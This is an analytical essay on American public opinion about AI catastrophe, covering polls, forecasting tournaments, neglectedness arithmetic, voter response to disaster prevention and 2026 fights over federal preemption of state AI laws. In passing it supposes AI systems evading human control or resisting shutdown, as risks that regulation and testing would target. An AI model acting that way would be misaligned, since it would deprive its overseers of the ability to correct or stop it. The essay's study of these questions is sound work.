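Public ratings are also starting to follow party politics. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* (2026) found that the share of American liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a similar gap, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling the risks of AI very serious. In Pew's 2025 survey, by contrast, about half of each party was more concerned than excited about AI. Liberals and conservatives lived through the same three years of AI progress, so new evidence alone can't easily explain why only liberals became more worried.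 If many people now take their view of AI from their party, public opinion contains even fewer independent judgments than before.

### Forecasters and AI researchers

A specialist would learn more from people who have studied the question but have no particular stake in it. In 2022 the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to collect such judgments. It recruited 89 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests) and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and related subjects. They estimated risks through 2100, debated them in teams over several months, and revised their estimates.

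The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert said 3%. For an AI disaster that killed at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were about 2% and 12%. Months of argument did little to narrow the gap between the two groups' estimates.

These superforecasters are a more serious challenge to the specialist than any poll of the public. They had time, incentives to think carefully and a record of accuracy, and they had heard the arguments. If she averages her 10% with their 2%, she gets 6%, a larger drop than the public's low ranking justified in the more plausible case above. But averaging is only a rough rule. Christensen describes a doctor who is 97% sure of a dose and learns that an equally good colleague has independently reached 96%. She should become more than 97% sure, although the average is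 lower.

The superforecasters had earned their reputations on questions that usually resolve within a year or two, but they did worse on AI. By 2025 the institute could check some of the tournament's short-term predictions. Superforecasters had given AI an average 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by then, and the experts had given it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups had badly underestimated the pace of progress, the superforecasters more so. That weakens the superforecasters' claim to special accuracy about AI, although they could still be right that it won't kill everyone.

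Experts and superforecasters no longer seem far apart on timing. In the spring of 2026, the institute asked both groups when AI would outperform top professionals in every mainly non-physical job. Assuming that this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). If the groups still disagree about catastrophe despite their similar timelines, they must disagree mostly about what such systems will do and whether anyone can control them. But the tournament's estimates of catastrophe are four years old and may have changed too.

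*The AI expectations gap* (2026) reports on Anthropic's surveys from August 2026, in which the company's staff and US adults largely agreed about what AI could already do. But 91% of the staff who answered expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. So ignorance of today's AI isn't the main reason the public expects less. The staff may know about unreleased models, which would be a good reason to trust their forecasts, but they also chose to work at a company that expects rapid progress. The question was about ability, and people can expect very capable AI without expecting a catastrophe.

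Elga's paper helps explain why informed people can argue about AI for months without agreeing. He describes two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion. They also disagree about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants, so Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of the questions relevant to abortion. If Ann sets all these questions aside, she has almost nothing left to judge Beth's reliability by. The equal weight view then doesn't clearly require her to compromise. Christensen is less sure that this excuses Ann from compromising, since she may still know that Beth is honest, intelligent and familiar with the arguments.

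The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar pattern in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). It brought together 22 people, half worried about AI and half skeptical, and had them look for the questions that best explained their disagreement. By the end, the worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the skeptics put it at 0.12%. Neither group had moved much toward the other. They differed about how quickly the world changes and how much proof an extraordinary prediction needs, and these beliefs affect a person's view of almost every question about AI.

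In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers, another informed group, estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median was 5%, and the mean was higher, at 16.2%, because some gave very high figures. A specialist who estimates 10% is therefore well within the range of estimates from people who build the technology. These researchers are not neutral judges either, since few people want to believe that their own work might cause human extinction.

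A specialist who takes these groups seriously could report two estimates, as Gregory Lewis suggests in *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017). The first would reflect only her own view of the evidence, say 10%, and the second would also account for what other informed people think, say 6%. Lewis thinks the first is usually more useful to publish. If every specialist published only the second, they would be adjusting to each other's already adjusted estimates, and nobody could tell how many had reached the conclusion independently.

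### Who becomes a specialist

People who think AI catastrophe is very unlikely rarely make a career of preventing it. Suppose 1,000 capable people study the arguments, 100 of them conclude that the risk is at least 10%, and those 100 go to work on it. A survey of the field would then find that everyone puts the risk at 10% or more. Anyone who wanted to know how convincing the arguments are would also need to hear from the other 900, whom the survey misses because they work elsewhere.

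Beckstead saw this problem in his own circle. He wrote that effective altruism, the movement to find the most effective ways of doing good, and LessWrong, an online forum founded by Yudkowsky, almost certainly had biases and blind spots. The people most drawn to these communities were the most likely to share those biases. Much of the AI risk field came from these communities. About 42% of the experts in the 2022 tournament had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. This difference may explain part of the gap between the two groups.

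One way around the problem is to present the arguments to newcomers and see what they conclude. Kestin and Soares tried this at Harvard on March 11, 2026, and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke for about 13 minutes on the case he and Yudkowsky make in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a physics lecturer, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions.

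Of about 180 attendees, 89 answered the same survey before and after. They estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power if companies went largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject moved most, with nine raising their estimates and none lowering them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

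The newcomers' answers fit the idea that the public ranks AI catastrophe low because it hasn't heard the arguments, but the newcomers had chosen to spend an evening at a talk with an alarming title, and 93% of them agreed beforehand that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority. In a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates, only about 40% agreed with the same statement. Soares was also both the main speaker and a co-author of the study, and some people may have given the answers they thought he wanted. Even without these problems, the result would mainly show that a practiced advocate can persuade people in an hour, as Beckstead's creationist could. To learn how strong the arguments are, researchers would have to choose the audience at random and give an equally skilled skeptic the same time to speak.

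Selection into the field makes specialists' agreement weaker evidence, but it doesn't affect their arguments. A researcher who reached an estimate of 10% by working through those arguments has little reason to change it when she learns how her colleagues entered the field. A researcher who holds that estimate mainly because her colleagues do should lower it, though much more because of the tournament and the survey of AI researchers than because of the public's ranking.

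## Is low public attention a reason to work on AI catastrophe?

A researcher who still puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 10% after reading the polls might see them as a further reason to work on the problem. If catastrophe is that likely and few people worry about it, then probably few are trying to prevent it, so one more person could make a large difference. Effective altruist organizations often reason this way when choosing problems to work on, and have set out the arithmetic in some detail.

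### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Most of these organizations compare problems by their importance, tractability and neglectedness. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, created the framework. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* gives each factor an exact definition, and calls the first two scale and solvability:

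- Scale = good done ÷ share of the problem solved
- Solvability = share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

When the three factors are multiplied, the middle terms cancel and leave the good done per extra dollar. The same formula works for an extra year of labor. Neglectedness measures the percentage by which an extra dollar increases the existing budget. An extra $1 million is a 10% increase for a problem that gets $10 million a year, but only 0.001% for one that gets $100 billion.

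Neglected problems look attractive because of diminishing returns. People usually take the best opportunities first, so later money goes to worse ones. Mass immunization of children saves lives very cheaply, for example, but governments and the Gates Foundation already pay for most of it. 80,000 Hours thinks returns are most likely logarithmic, which means every doubling of resources solves the same share of the problem. The effect of an extra dollar would then be inversely proportional to the money the problem already gets.

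Suppose two problems are equally important, and doubling the money spent on either would solve 1% of it. One gets $10 billion a year and the other $100 million. The last column of the table shows what happens if public indifference makes the neglected problem ten times harder to solve.

| | Well-funded problem | Neglected problem | Neglected problem, indifferent public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
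| Spending per year | $10 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| Share solved by doubling it | 1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Average share solved per extra $1 million | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
| Value of an extra dollar | 1 | 100 | 10 |

Even if the public is indifferent, a dollar does ten times as much good on the neglected problem. Indifference would have to cut solvability to a hundredth to cancel the advantage. But the advantage shrinks as the problem gets more funding, and in the last column it disappears once funding reaches $1 billion a year.

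A factor of ten is also smaller than it sounds. 80,000 Hours scores problems on a scale where two points equal a factor of ten. It is reasonably confident in a gap of four points, or a factor of 100, but considers a gap of up to three more of a close call. So indifference worth a factor of ten would turn a fairly confident recommendation into a doubtful one.

Public indifference hinders some kinds of work more than others. A senator is unlikely to spend months on a bill that voters don't care about, so a lobbyist may well be nine-tenths less effective. An engineer looking for ways to detect deception in AI systems needs a salary and computers, and voters' priorities hardly affect her chances of success.

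*Against neglectedness*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that effective altruists give neglectedness too much weight. The total spent on a problem reveals little about how steeply returns fall, and the essay argues that even a brief look at the problem itself is better evidence. The formula also works badly where the benefits come only once the work is complete, as with a flood wall. If AI companies can avoid catastrophe only with a complete method for controlling their systems, early spending may achieve nothing unless later spending completes that method.

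### Do voters reward prevention?

80,000 Hours adds that neglect is a good sign only if other people neglect the problem for bad reasons. One bad reason would be that politicians gain nothing from preventing disasters. Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested this in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, using American data on natural disasters such as floods, storms and earthquakes.

Healy and Malhotra combined county results from the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with records of disaster damage and federal spending. Their data covered most of the 3,141 US counties. Relief spending went mostly to individuals, such as farmers who had lost crops, while preparedness spending paid for projects such as flood control and earthquake planning. They compared each county with itself over time, so that lasting differences between counties could not produce the result.

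Voters rewarded spending on disaster relief. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there, or one extra vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

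To find out what preparedness was worth, the researchers looked at whether counties that had received more of it later suffered less damage. A 1% increase over two presidential terms went with 0.105% less damage in the next one. They turned this into a return per dollar:

- Damage avoided: 0.105% of $47.0 billion ≈ $49.4 million
- Cost: 1% of $670 million = $6.7 million
- Damage avoided per dollar: $49.4 million ÷ $6.7 million ≈ $7.37

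That covers one four-year term. After adding later terms and adjusting for interest and for levees wearing out, they estimate a total of about $15 for each dollar. The statistical margin of error alone runs from about $3 to $27. The estimate is also an average over past projects, and the next dollar would probably achieve less because governments tend to fund the most urgent projects first.

Healy and Malhotra concluded that voters reward disaster relief but not prevention. Their data also fit a narrower reading, which is that people may mainly reward direct payments. Voters rewarded only relief that went directly to individuals. Debris removal, which helps a whole town, won the president's party no more votes than preparedness did.

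Surveys suggest that voters do value prevention. In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) asked 2,932 American adults whether the government should put disaster prevention or relief first, and 69% chose prevention while 20% chose relief. Respondents also judged imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programs to pay for prevention or relief. Spending on prevention gained the governors 3.3 times as much support as spending on relief. Voters also approved nine of the 11 referendums on disaster preparedness held between 1990 and 2022, a slightly higher rate than for state referendums in general.

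Both results can be right, because Gilens and colleagues told respondents what each governor had spent, while real voters rarely hear about a flood that a levee prevented. Gilens and colleagues also cite evidence that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief than prevention. If the main obstacles are that voters don't see prevention and legislators misjudge what voters want, advocates can do something about both, and the problem is more solvable than the election data suggest. Healy and Malhotra themselves mention airport security, which every passenger sees and which the US government expanded enormously after September 11, 2001.

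The benefits of rules against AI catastrophe would be almost invisible to voters. If a safety test stops a dangerous system before release, voters never see the harm it prevented, so they have no reason to feel grateful.

### Why rare catastrophes get little attention

Floods recur, so voters and officials can learn from the last one. In a classic tragedy of the commons, such as overfishing, each boat gains by taking more until the fish run out, but communities can learn from bad seasons and agree on limits. In his Cambridge lecture *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener described a different problem, in which people misjudge and mismanage catastrophes too rare for anyone to learn from.

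Wiener gives three causes of neglect. One is the unavailability heuristic, in which people dismiss a danger because no example comes to mind. Another is mass numbing, in which people's feelings don't grow in proportion to the number of victims, so a billion deaths don't seem a thousand times worse than a million. The last is underdeterrence, in which the threat of lawsuits gives companies no reason to prevent human extinction because nobody would be left to sue.

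The public has often worried more than experts about familiar dangers. Wiener expects experts to worry more than the public about rare catastrophes, and AI specialists fit his prediction. Earthquake research shows a milder version of this gap. Building owners tend to play down protective measures that engineers recommend, according to the review *High impact low probability events*.

Wiener thinks the inability to learn from experience is a better argument for early precautions than uncertainty is, but he does not think it justifies every precaution. Officials can pick the wrong catastrophe to prepare for, or reduce one catastrophic risk in a way that increases another.

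His account explains why people might overlook extinction, but they give it a low priority even when someone brings it up. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found that 63% of a small American sample agreed that reducing extinction risk should be society's very highest priority. But when another sample ranked it against seven other issues, it came sixth, below health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and above only transportation and car crashes.

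The median American respondent put the chance of human extinction this century at 5%, and 92% of respondents thought humanity could do something to reduce it. But the median respondent said the chance would have to reach 30% before preventing extinction should be the top priority.

The researchers tried to change this. They asked some participants how likely an event that would kill everyone in a city of one million would have to be before preventing it should be the top priority, then asked the same about extinction. Answering the city question first lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but participants gave extinction no more priority over health care or education than before. A 10-to-15-minute lesson on multiplying probabilities by consequences did not change their priorities either. Advocates who hope to raise AI risk in the public's ranking by explaining the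 stakes should expect slow progress, which is a reason to rate political work as somewhat less solvable.

Coleman and colleagues also asked respondents what share of the world's income goes to reducing extinction risks. The median guess was 2%, which would be more than $2 trillion a year across all such risks. People who believe that may see little need to demand more, although respondents did say the share should be 11%. If many of them assume that someone is already dealing with the problem, their indifference comes from a mistake about resources, and the problem is neglected for a bad reason in 80,000 Hours' sense.

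### Neglected for good reasons

Most problems that the public ignores deserve little attention. Nobody campaigns against untied shoelaces, for example, because the harm is tiny. Public indifference is only weak evidence that AI catastrophe is unlikely, but anyone using the framework still needs evidence other than low public attention to show that the problem is large.

People may also ignore a problem because they can't do much about it. 80,000 Hours gives the example of aging, which causes almost two-thirds of the world's ill health. Very few institutes study how to prevent it, partly because many scientists think prevention is extremely hard. A skeptic could say the same about controlling AI systems more capable than their makers.

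80,000 Hours also makes the more ambitious argument that someone who cares about a problem ten times as much as the average person should expect working on it to do about ten times as much good by her own standards. It applies this to future generations, whom it thinks society badly undervalues. The argument is reasonable when people disagree about values, but when they disagree about the odds of catastrophe, it works only if her estimate is right. A donor who thinks catastrophe is 100 times as likely as other people do will see a neglected opportunity even if her estimate is wrong.

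Public attention is also a poor measure of resources. 80,000 Hours scores money, full-time staff and active supporters separately, and one can change without the others. Most American adults in the Quinnipiac poll were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but concern alone doesn't fund laboratories or train researchers. Resources can grow without public attention. Most progress on aging probably comes from biomedical research with other aims, and AI companies have commercial reasons to make their systems follow instructions, regardless of public concern about extinction.

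### How neglected is AI safety in 2026?

Estimates of the field's size are rough, but they all show fast growth. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) put the number of full-time workers at about 1,100, with 600 in technical research and 500 in policy and other work, up from about 400 in the same author's 2022 count. Technical staff had doubled in three years, and the rest had grown fivefold. The figures depend on guesses about how many people at each organization work on safety, and one commenter thought the total was much too low. If the field kept growing at about 40% a year, it would have around 1,500 workers in 2026.

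*An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate that about $9 million was spent on AI safety in 2017. If each of the 1,100 workers in 2025 cost $250,000 in pay, computing and overheads, the field spent about $275 million that year, roughly 30 times as much. That is still less than a thousandth of the $300 billion or so that goes to global health, according to 80,000 Hours. AI safety is still a small field, but it has lost much of the advantage it had in 2017 from being neglected.

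Funding for AI safety may grow. In *AI safety philanthropic capital*, Pierre Chuzeville (2026) warns of a possible "funding shock" and starts from an estimate that philanthropists could spend $37 billion to $100 billion a year across all causes. If 1% of that went to AI safety, it would add $370 million to $1 billion a year. Total spending would then be about two to five times its 2025 level, and if returns are logarithmic, an extra dollar would do between a half and a fifth as much good as it did in 2025.

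Money can also grow faster than the number of skilled people able to use it. The *AI safety funder bulletin* describes a fund that has historically given about $6 million a year in 100 to 200 grants, with part-time staff equal to about one full-time employee. Those staff have to handle two to four successful applications a week, plus all the rejected ones. In April 2026 the fund was still hiring new leadership. Another $6 million from a donor might achieve less there than one experienced grantmaker would.

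### When both high and low concern count in favor

As public concern about AI has risen, some advocates who once cited low concern as a sign that the problem was neglected have begun to cite high concern as a democratic reason to act. Either inference might be sound, but someone who relies on both will recommend work on AI whatever the public thinks, so poll results cannot support that recommendation.

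She can avoid this by saying in advance how much attention should change each factor. Public concern attracts money and staff, which makes the next dollar less valuable, but it may also make laws easier to pass, which makes it more valuable. If concern quadruples spending and doubles solvability, the next dollar does half as much good as before, but it does twice as much if those multipliers are reversed.

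Her claim could then be wrong. Someone who called AI safety the best use of a dollar in 2017 because the field had only $9 million should think a dollar now does about a thirtieth as much good, unless the problem has become larger or easier to work on. Both are plausible, since catastrophe may seem closer than it did in 2017 and researchers can now run experiments on highly capable AI systems that did not exist then. But she would have to show that these changes add up to a factor of 30, and she can't show that with a poll in which AI comes 29th.

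## Is public support for AI rules a mandate for catastrophic-risk policy?

Campaigners for AI rules usually cite polls that ask Americans only about those rules, without comparing AI to issues like the economy and the war. In these polls, between 60% and 90% of Americans support the rules, depending on the rule and the wording. Some campaigners call this a mandate. If they are right, AI's low ranking matters much less, because voters have already approved the policy, even if they give other issues higher priority.

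### How much support there is

The most detailed evidence comes from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely US voters on June 10–11. Respondents mostly chose between two approaches at a time. "Mandatory standards" would require companies to build safety and security measures into their most advanced models, including guardrails to stop people from using AI to make bioweapons and to stop AI from evading human control. Under "no regulation", only users would be held responsible for illegal activity. A ban would stop companies from building anything more powerful than today's systems until research proved it safe.

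| Choice offered | First option | Second option | Not sure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory standards or a ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| Required or voluntary review of the most capable models | 65% | 22% | 13% |
| Standards led by government or by companies | 62% | 24% | 14% |

The institute asked about federal oversight in eight ways, and a majority supported it each time. Support was lowest, at 59%, for having the federal government check top models for national-security risks. In response to a separate set of statements, 84% agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should make sure someone addresses it.

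The institute campaigns for AI regulation and wrote the questions itself. It also recruited respondents from online panels that people choose to join, so its 4.2-point margin of error doesn't account for differences between volunteers and other voters. Weighting the sample by age, education and past vote corrects for only some of those differences. In its favor, the institute says YouGov repeated some of its questions in 2023 and got similar answers. A more serious problem is that the institute's preferred side got 78% against "no regulation", which is an easy alternative to beat. Many companies that resist binding rules accept voluntary testing, and against voluntary review the same side got 65%.

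Pollsters with no stake in the result have found much the same. AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults in late September 2026, drawing them at random from a panel that people cannot volunteer for. About eight in ten wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority, with similar shares in both parties (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In the Quinnipiac University Poll from the same week, 86% supported independent safety standards and 9% opposed them, while 74% called it very important for the country to establish guardrails.

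### What would make support a mandate

In *Myth of the Presidential Mandate* (1990), the political scientist Robert Dahl argued that an election alone cannot show which of the winner's policies the voters wanted. Suppose a candidate promises cheaper medicine and a ban on advanced AI, and wins 55% of the vote. If 45 of those 55 points came from people who wanted the medicine but opposed the ban, and all of her opponent's voters opposed the ban too, then at most 10% of voters supported it.

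Polls on single policies avoid this problem because respondents judge each policy separately. But an official can rely on the answers only if people approved a clearly defined policy, would give the same answer next year, and would still want the policy after learning what they would have to give up for it.

Most of the poll questions are vague. An official who reads that 86% want "independent safety standards" doesn't learn who should write them, which companies they should cover, or what should happen to a company that fails to meet them. Gallup found that 80% of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result, but it did not ask which rules. Balara (2025), in *Fox News Poll*, reports that 8 in 10 registered voters wanted a careful approach to AI but agreed little on who should regulate it.

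A few pollsters asked about specific powers. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) surveyed 1,690 adults and found that 89% would require companies to publish safety test results for their most powerful systems. The same share wanted independent review before release, and 80% would let the federal government block a risky system.

Answers like these are specific enough to help settle a dispute over whether AI safety checks should be required or voluntary. On September 29, 2026, President Trump announced that AI companies had agreed to police themselves, with outside safety assessments of their models, instead of facing new federal rules. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) notes that Quinnipiac published its results the next day. Quinnipiac had asked about requiring companies to meet standards, and the AI Policy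 Institute's respondents preferred required review to voluntary review by nearly three to one. These results weaken any argument that the agreement gives people the independent checks they asked for, as a defender of it could claim.

### Would people give the same answer again?

The political scientist Philip Converse gave the classic reason for doubt in 1964. Researchers had asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical issue, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected from coin flips. Converse concluded that many respondents had no opinion and made one up when asked.

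Others have since defended the public. Christopher Achen blamed much of the wavering on vague questions. Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro, who studied more than a thousand repeated survey questions, found that overall public opinion seldom shifts much, because individuals' random changes cancel out.

Few people have probably thought hard about pre-release testing of AI models, so Converse's worry surely applies to some of these respondents. But people who guess between two options should split about evenly. Only 8% chose no regulation over mandatory standards, so at most about 16% of the sample were guessing. When the choice was between standards and a ban, 21% chose the ban, so up to about 42% could have been guessing. The public's preference for some rules over none is therefore firmer than its preference for standards over a ban.

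This reasoning fails if the question pushes people who have no opinion toward one side. Agree-or-disagree questions do this because some people agree with almost any statement, a habit known as acquiescence. In a 1970s experiment by Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, about 60% of respondents agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime. In a matching group that heard the reverse statement, 57% agreed that social conditions are more to blame.

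The institute's 84% comes from a question of this kind. The question also joined two claims, that the risk is serious and that Congress should act, so someone who believed only one of them had no good answer. To find out how much acquiescence inflated the figure, the institute could have asked half the sample whether Congress should leave the matter to AI companies. The forced-choice questions don't have this flaw, and they found lower support, at 62% to 78%. Those figures are a better guide, and they are still large majorities.

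Party loyalty is probably the greater threat to the stability of public support. The institute found that nearly as many Republicans (77%) as Democrats (82%) preferred mandatory standards to no regulation. But AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats and only 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, and in YouGov's surveys only liberals had grown more worried about human extinction since 2023. If AI safety becomes a Democratic cause, Republican voters may start to see proposed rules as the other party's idea.

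Most voters have not yet taken their view of AI policy from a party. In Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), 42% of registered voters thought Democrats would handle AI better and 29% thought Republicans would. The remaining 29% saw no difference or had no opinion. On the other six issues in the poll, from health care to corruption, that share ranged from 9% to 22%. AP-NORC let respondents reject both parties, and 39% trusted neither on AI.

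### What would people give up?

Pollsters often try to include a downside by adding that the rules might slow AI down, but for most respondents this is hardly a downside. In the AP-NORC poll, 64% already thought AI was developing too fast, and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Asking people who think AI is moving too fast whether they want safety standards "even if it slows down AI development" hardly tests whether they would give up something they value.

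Competition with China is a better test, because many people who dislike the pace of AI would also dislike losing a race. When Fox News asked respondents to choose, about 8 in 10 preferred careful development and 2 in 10 preferred moving rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. Quinnipiac asked about the two aims separately, and 69% said staying ahead of China was important, while 81% put safety before innovation. Claims Journal points out that those two figures don't show which aim people would sacrifice for the other. The Fox result suggests most would sacrifice some speed, though "careful" is an attractive word and the question did not describe what losing to China would involve.

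Stating a dollar cost often changes poll answers more than describing an abstract tradeoff does. In a 2018 AP-NORC poll, 57% of Americans were willing to pay $1 a month to fight climate change, but only 23% would pay $40 a month. The pollsters who asked about AI rules did not put a price on them or ask whether people would wait an extra year for a new drug in exchange for them. A useful experiment would be to describe the same rule to several random groups, give each group a different monthly cost, and find the cost at which support falls below half.

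The result hardly matters for some policies. If testing cost AI companies $1 billion a year and they passed all of it on to American households, each household would pay about $8 a year. Support would have to be extremely shallow to disappear at that price. But a long halt to AI development could reduce investment, share prices and the supply of new medicines, and the polls give almost no evidence that people would accept those losses.

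### Support for which danger?

People can want AI rules without thinking about catastrophe. AP-NORC found about as much support for protecting workers as for keeping AI under human control. In Morning Consult's survey, misinformation, job losses and privacy ranked ahead of risks to civilization. Even among Quinnipiac respondents worried about harm to humanity, more feared humans misusing AI than feared autonomous agents.

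The AI Policy Institute's main question partly answers this objection, because 78% chose standards that explicitly covered bioweapons and loss of control, so the mention of extreme dangers did not put them off. But anyone who wanted some rules for AI companies, for any reason, had to pick that option, since the alternative was no rules. An experimenter could learn more by describing identical rules to two groups, telling one that they would prevent mass death and the other that they would prevent fraud.

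Why people support a rule matters less when the same rule serves several purposes. A law that makes companies test their models before release helps both a voter who fears scams and one who fears extinction. Their reasons matter more when someone has to divide resources between those purposes. If Congress gave a new testing agency 100 engineers, its director would have to decide how many should check for biased hiring tools and how many for models that resist shutdown. A director who assigned 90 of them to shutdown could not use the polls to justify that choice. She would need another justification that Congress accepted, such as the severity of the harm.

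### Why salience decides whether support counts

Officials often ignore majorities that aren't paying attention. Pepper Culpepper, a political scientist, explained why in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), a study of the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. A hostile takeover can eliminate thousands of jobs, but voters seldom follow the rules that govern it. Politicians therefore had little to gain from taking up the issue and deferred to corporate managers, who knew the subject, had skilled lobbyists and could often write the rules through informal committees. Culpepper found that managers lost much of this advantage when voters paid more attention, because politicians could then win votes by opposing them.

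Voters call AI regulation urgent when pollsters ask about it, but few say it decided their vote. In May 2026, almost 8 in 10 registered voters said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation (Balara, 2026, *Fox News Poll*). In September, Quinnipiac found that 71% preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails. But when the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked after the midterms what had driven people's votes, AI came last, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should now crack down on, respondents still put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies.

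If 1% of voters choose a candidate based on AI policy, that is 20,000 people in a state with two million voters. Suppose 80% of them favor strict rules, and a senator supports those rules while her opponent is against them. She would get 16,000 of these votes to her opponent's 4,000, a lead of 12,000, or 0.6% of all the votes in the race. That could decide a very close election, but in most states she could gain more votes by taking a popular position on gas prices.

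Congressional staff seem to have made a similar calculation. In spring 2026, Punchbowl News asked senior staff to name the three issues that would matter most to voters in the midterms. 93% named inflation, 74% the economy and 37% health care. AI and data centers together got 6%, and the share was nearly the same among both parties' staff.

The staff could be wrong about voters. Only 5% of staff listed voting rights and protecting democracy, but on election day about 3 in 10 voters called the state of democracy the country's most important issue. Staff may also have underestimated how important AI is to voters, although Cygnal's 1% suggests not by much. Either way, staff who advise a senator on how to spend the week act on their own impression of voters. Until that impression changes, high public support for AI rules lets the senator vote for them but gives little reason to write them.

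### Preemption and the 99–1 vote

Culpepper's account suggests that AI companies would win while few voters are watching. They came close in 2025, when several large companies wanted Congress to stop states from regulating AI and the House included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in that year's tax and spending bill. Senator Ted Cruz put a version in the Senate's bill and agreed with Senator Marsha Blackburn to shorten it to five years and exempt some laws on children and performers. Blackburn then withdrew from the agreement and moved to strike the whole provision. On July 1, the Senate removed it by a vote of 99 to 1.

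The margin exaggerates how united senators were. Once the moratorium was certain to lose, its supporters had no reason to defend it on the record, and even Cruz voted to remove it. Public attention doesn't explain the defeat very well, since AI ranked low among people's concerns that summer, but Republican governors, state attorneys general, child-safety groups and musicians had all lobbied against the moratorium. Organized groups can sometimes substitute for an attentive public, at least when they want to stop a measure. Most of these groups were defending laws on children, fraud and artists' voices rather than laws on catastrophic risk.

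The companies' allies kept trying to override state AI laws. In November 2025 Republican lawmakers were circulating language to do so, which they hoped to attach to the annual defense bill, according to Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). When this failed, Trump signed an executive order in December that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would override state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The dispute was still going on in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase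 State AI* (2026).

These later attempts fit Culpepper's account better than the Senate vote does, because a defense bill, an executive order and a lunch at the White House all attract less public scrutiny than a separate bill on the Senate floor. Voters reject barring states from regulating AI about as clearly as they reject anything in AI policy. In an AI Policy Institute poll, 16% supported it, while 50% would let states act until Congress does and 20% would let them set their own rules indefinitely. Even among Republicans, support was only 20%.

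Not every poll on preemption measured this opinion. *AI Polling Memo* (2026), from the advocacy group Public Citizen, reports that 81% of likely voters agreed that Congress should not stop states from protecting children's safety and privacy online. California and New York have also passed laws that require the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. A federal law could override those two laws but leave state protections for children in place, and the 81% result would not be evidence that voters oppose it.

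### What the midterms showed

The 2026 midterms were the first American elections in which rich donors on both sides of the AI debate spent heavily. Most of the money went through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, whose donors include Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Public First (not the British research firm of the same name) has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 congressional races, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

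The two networks spent most of their money before November (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*). The largest contest was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th district, where they spent more than $21 million for and against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law. Bores lost, so Leading the Future, which had opposed him, could claim a win, but the victor, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Because a supporter of AI rules was likely to win either way, the primary was a poor test of whether voters wanted those rules.

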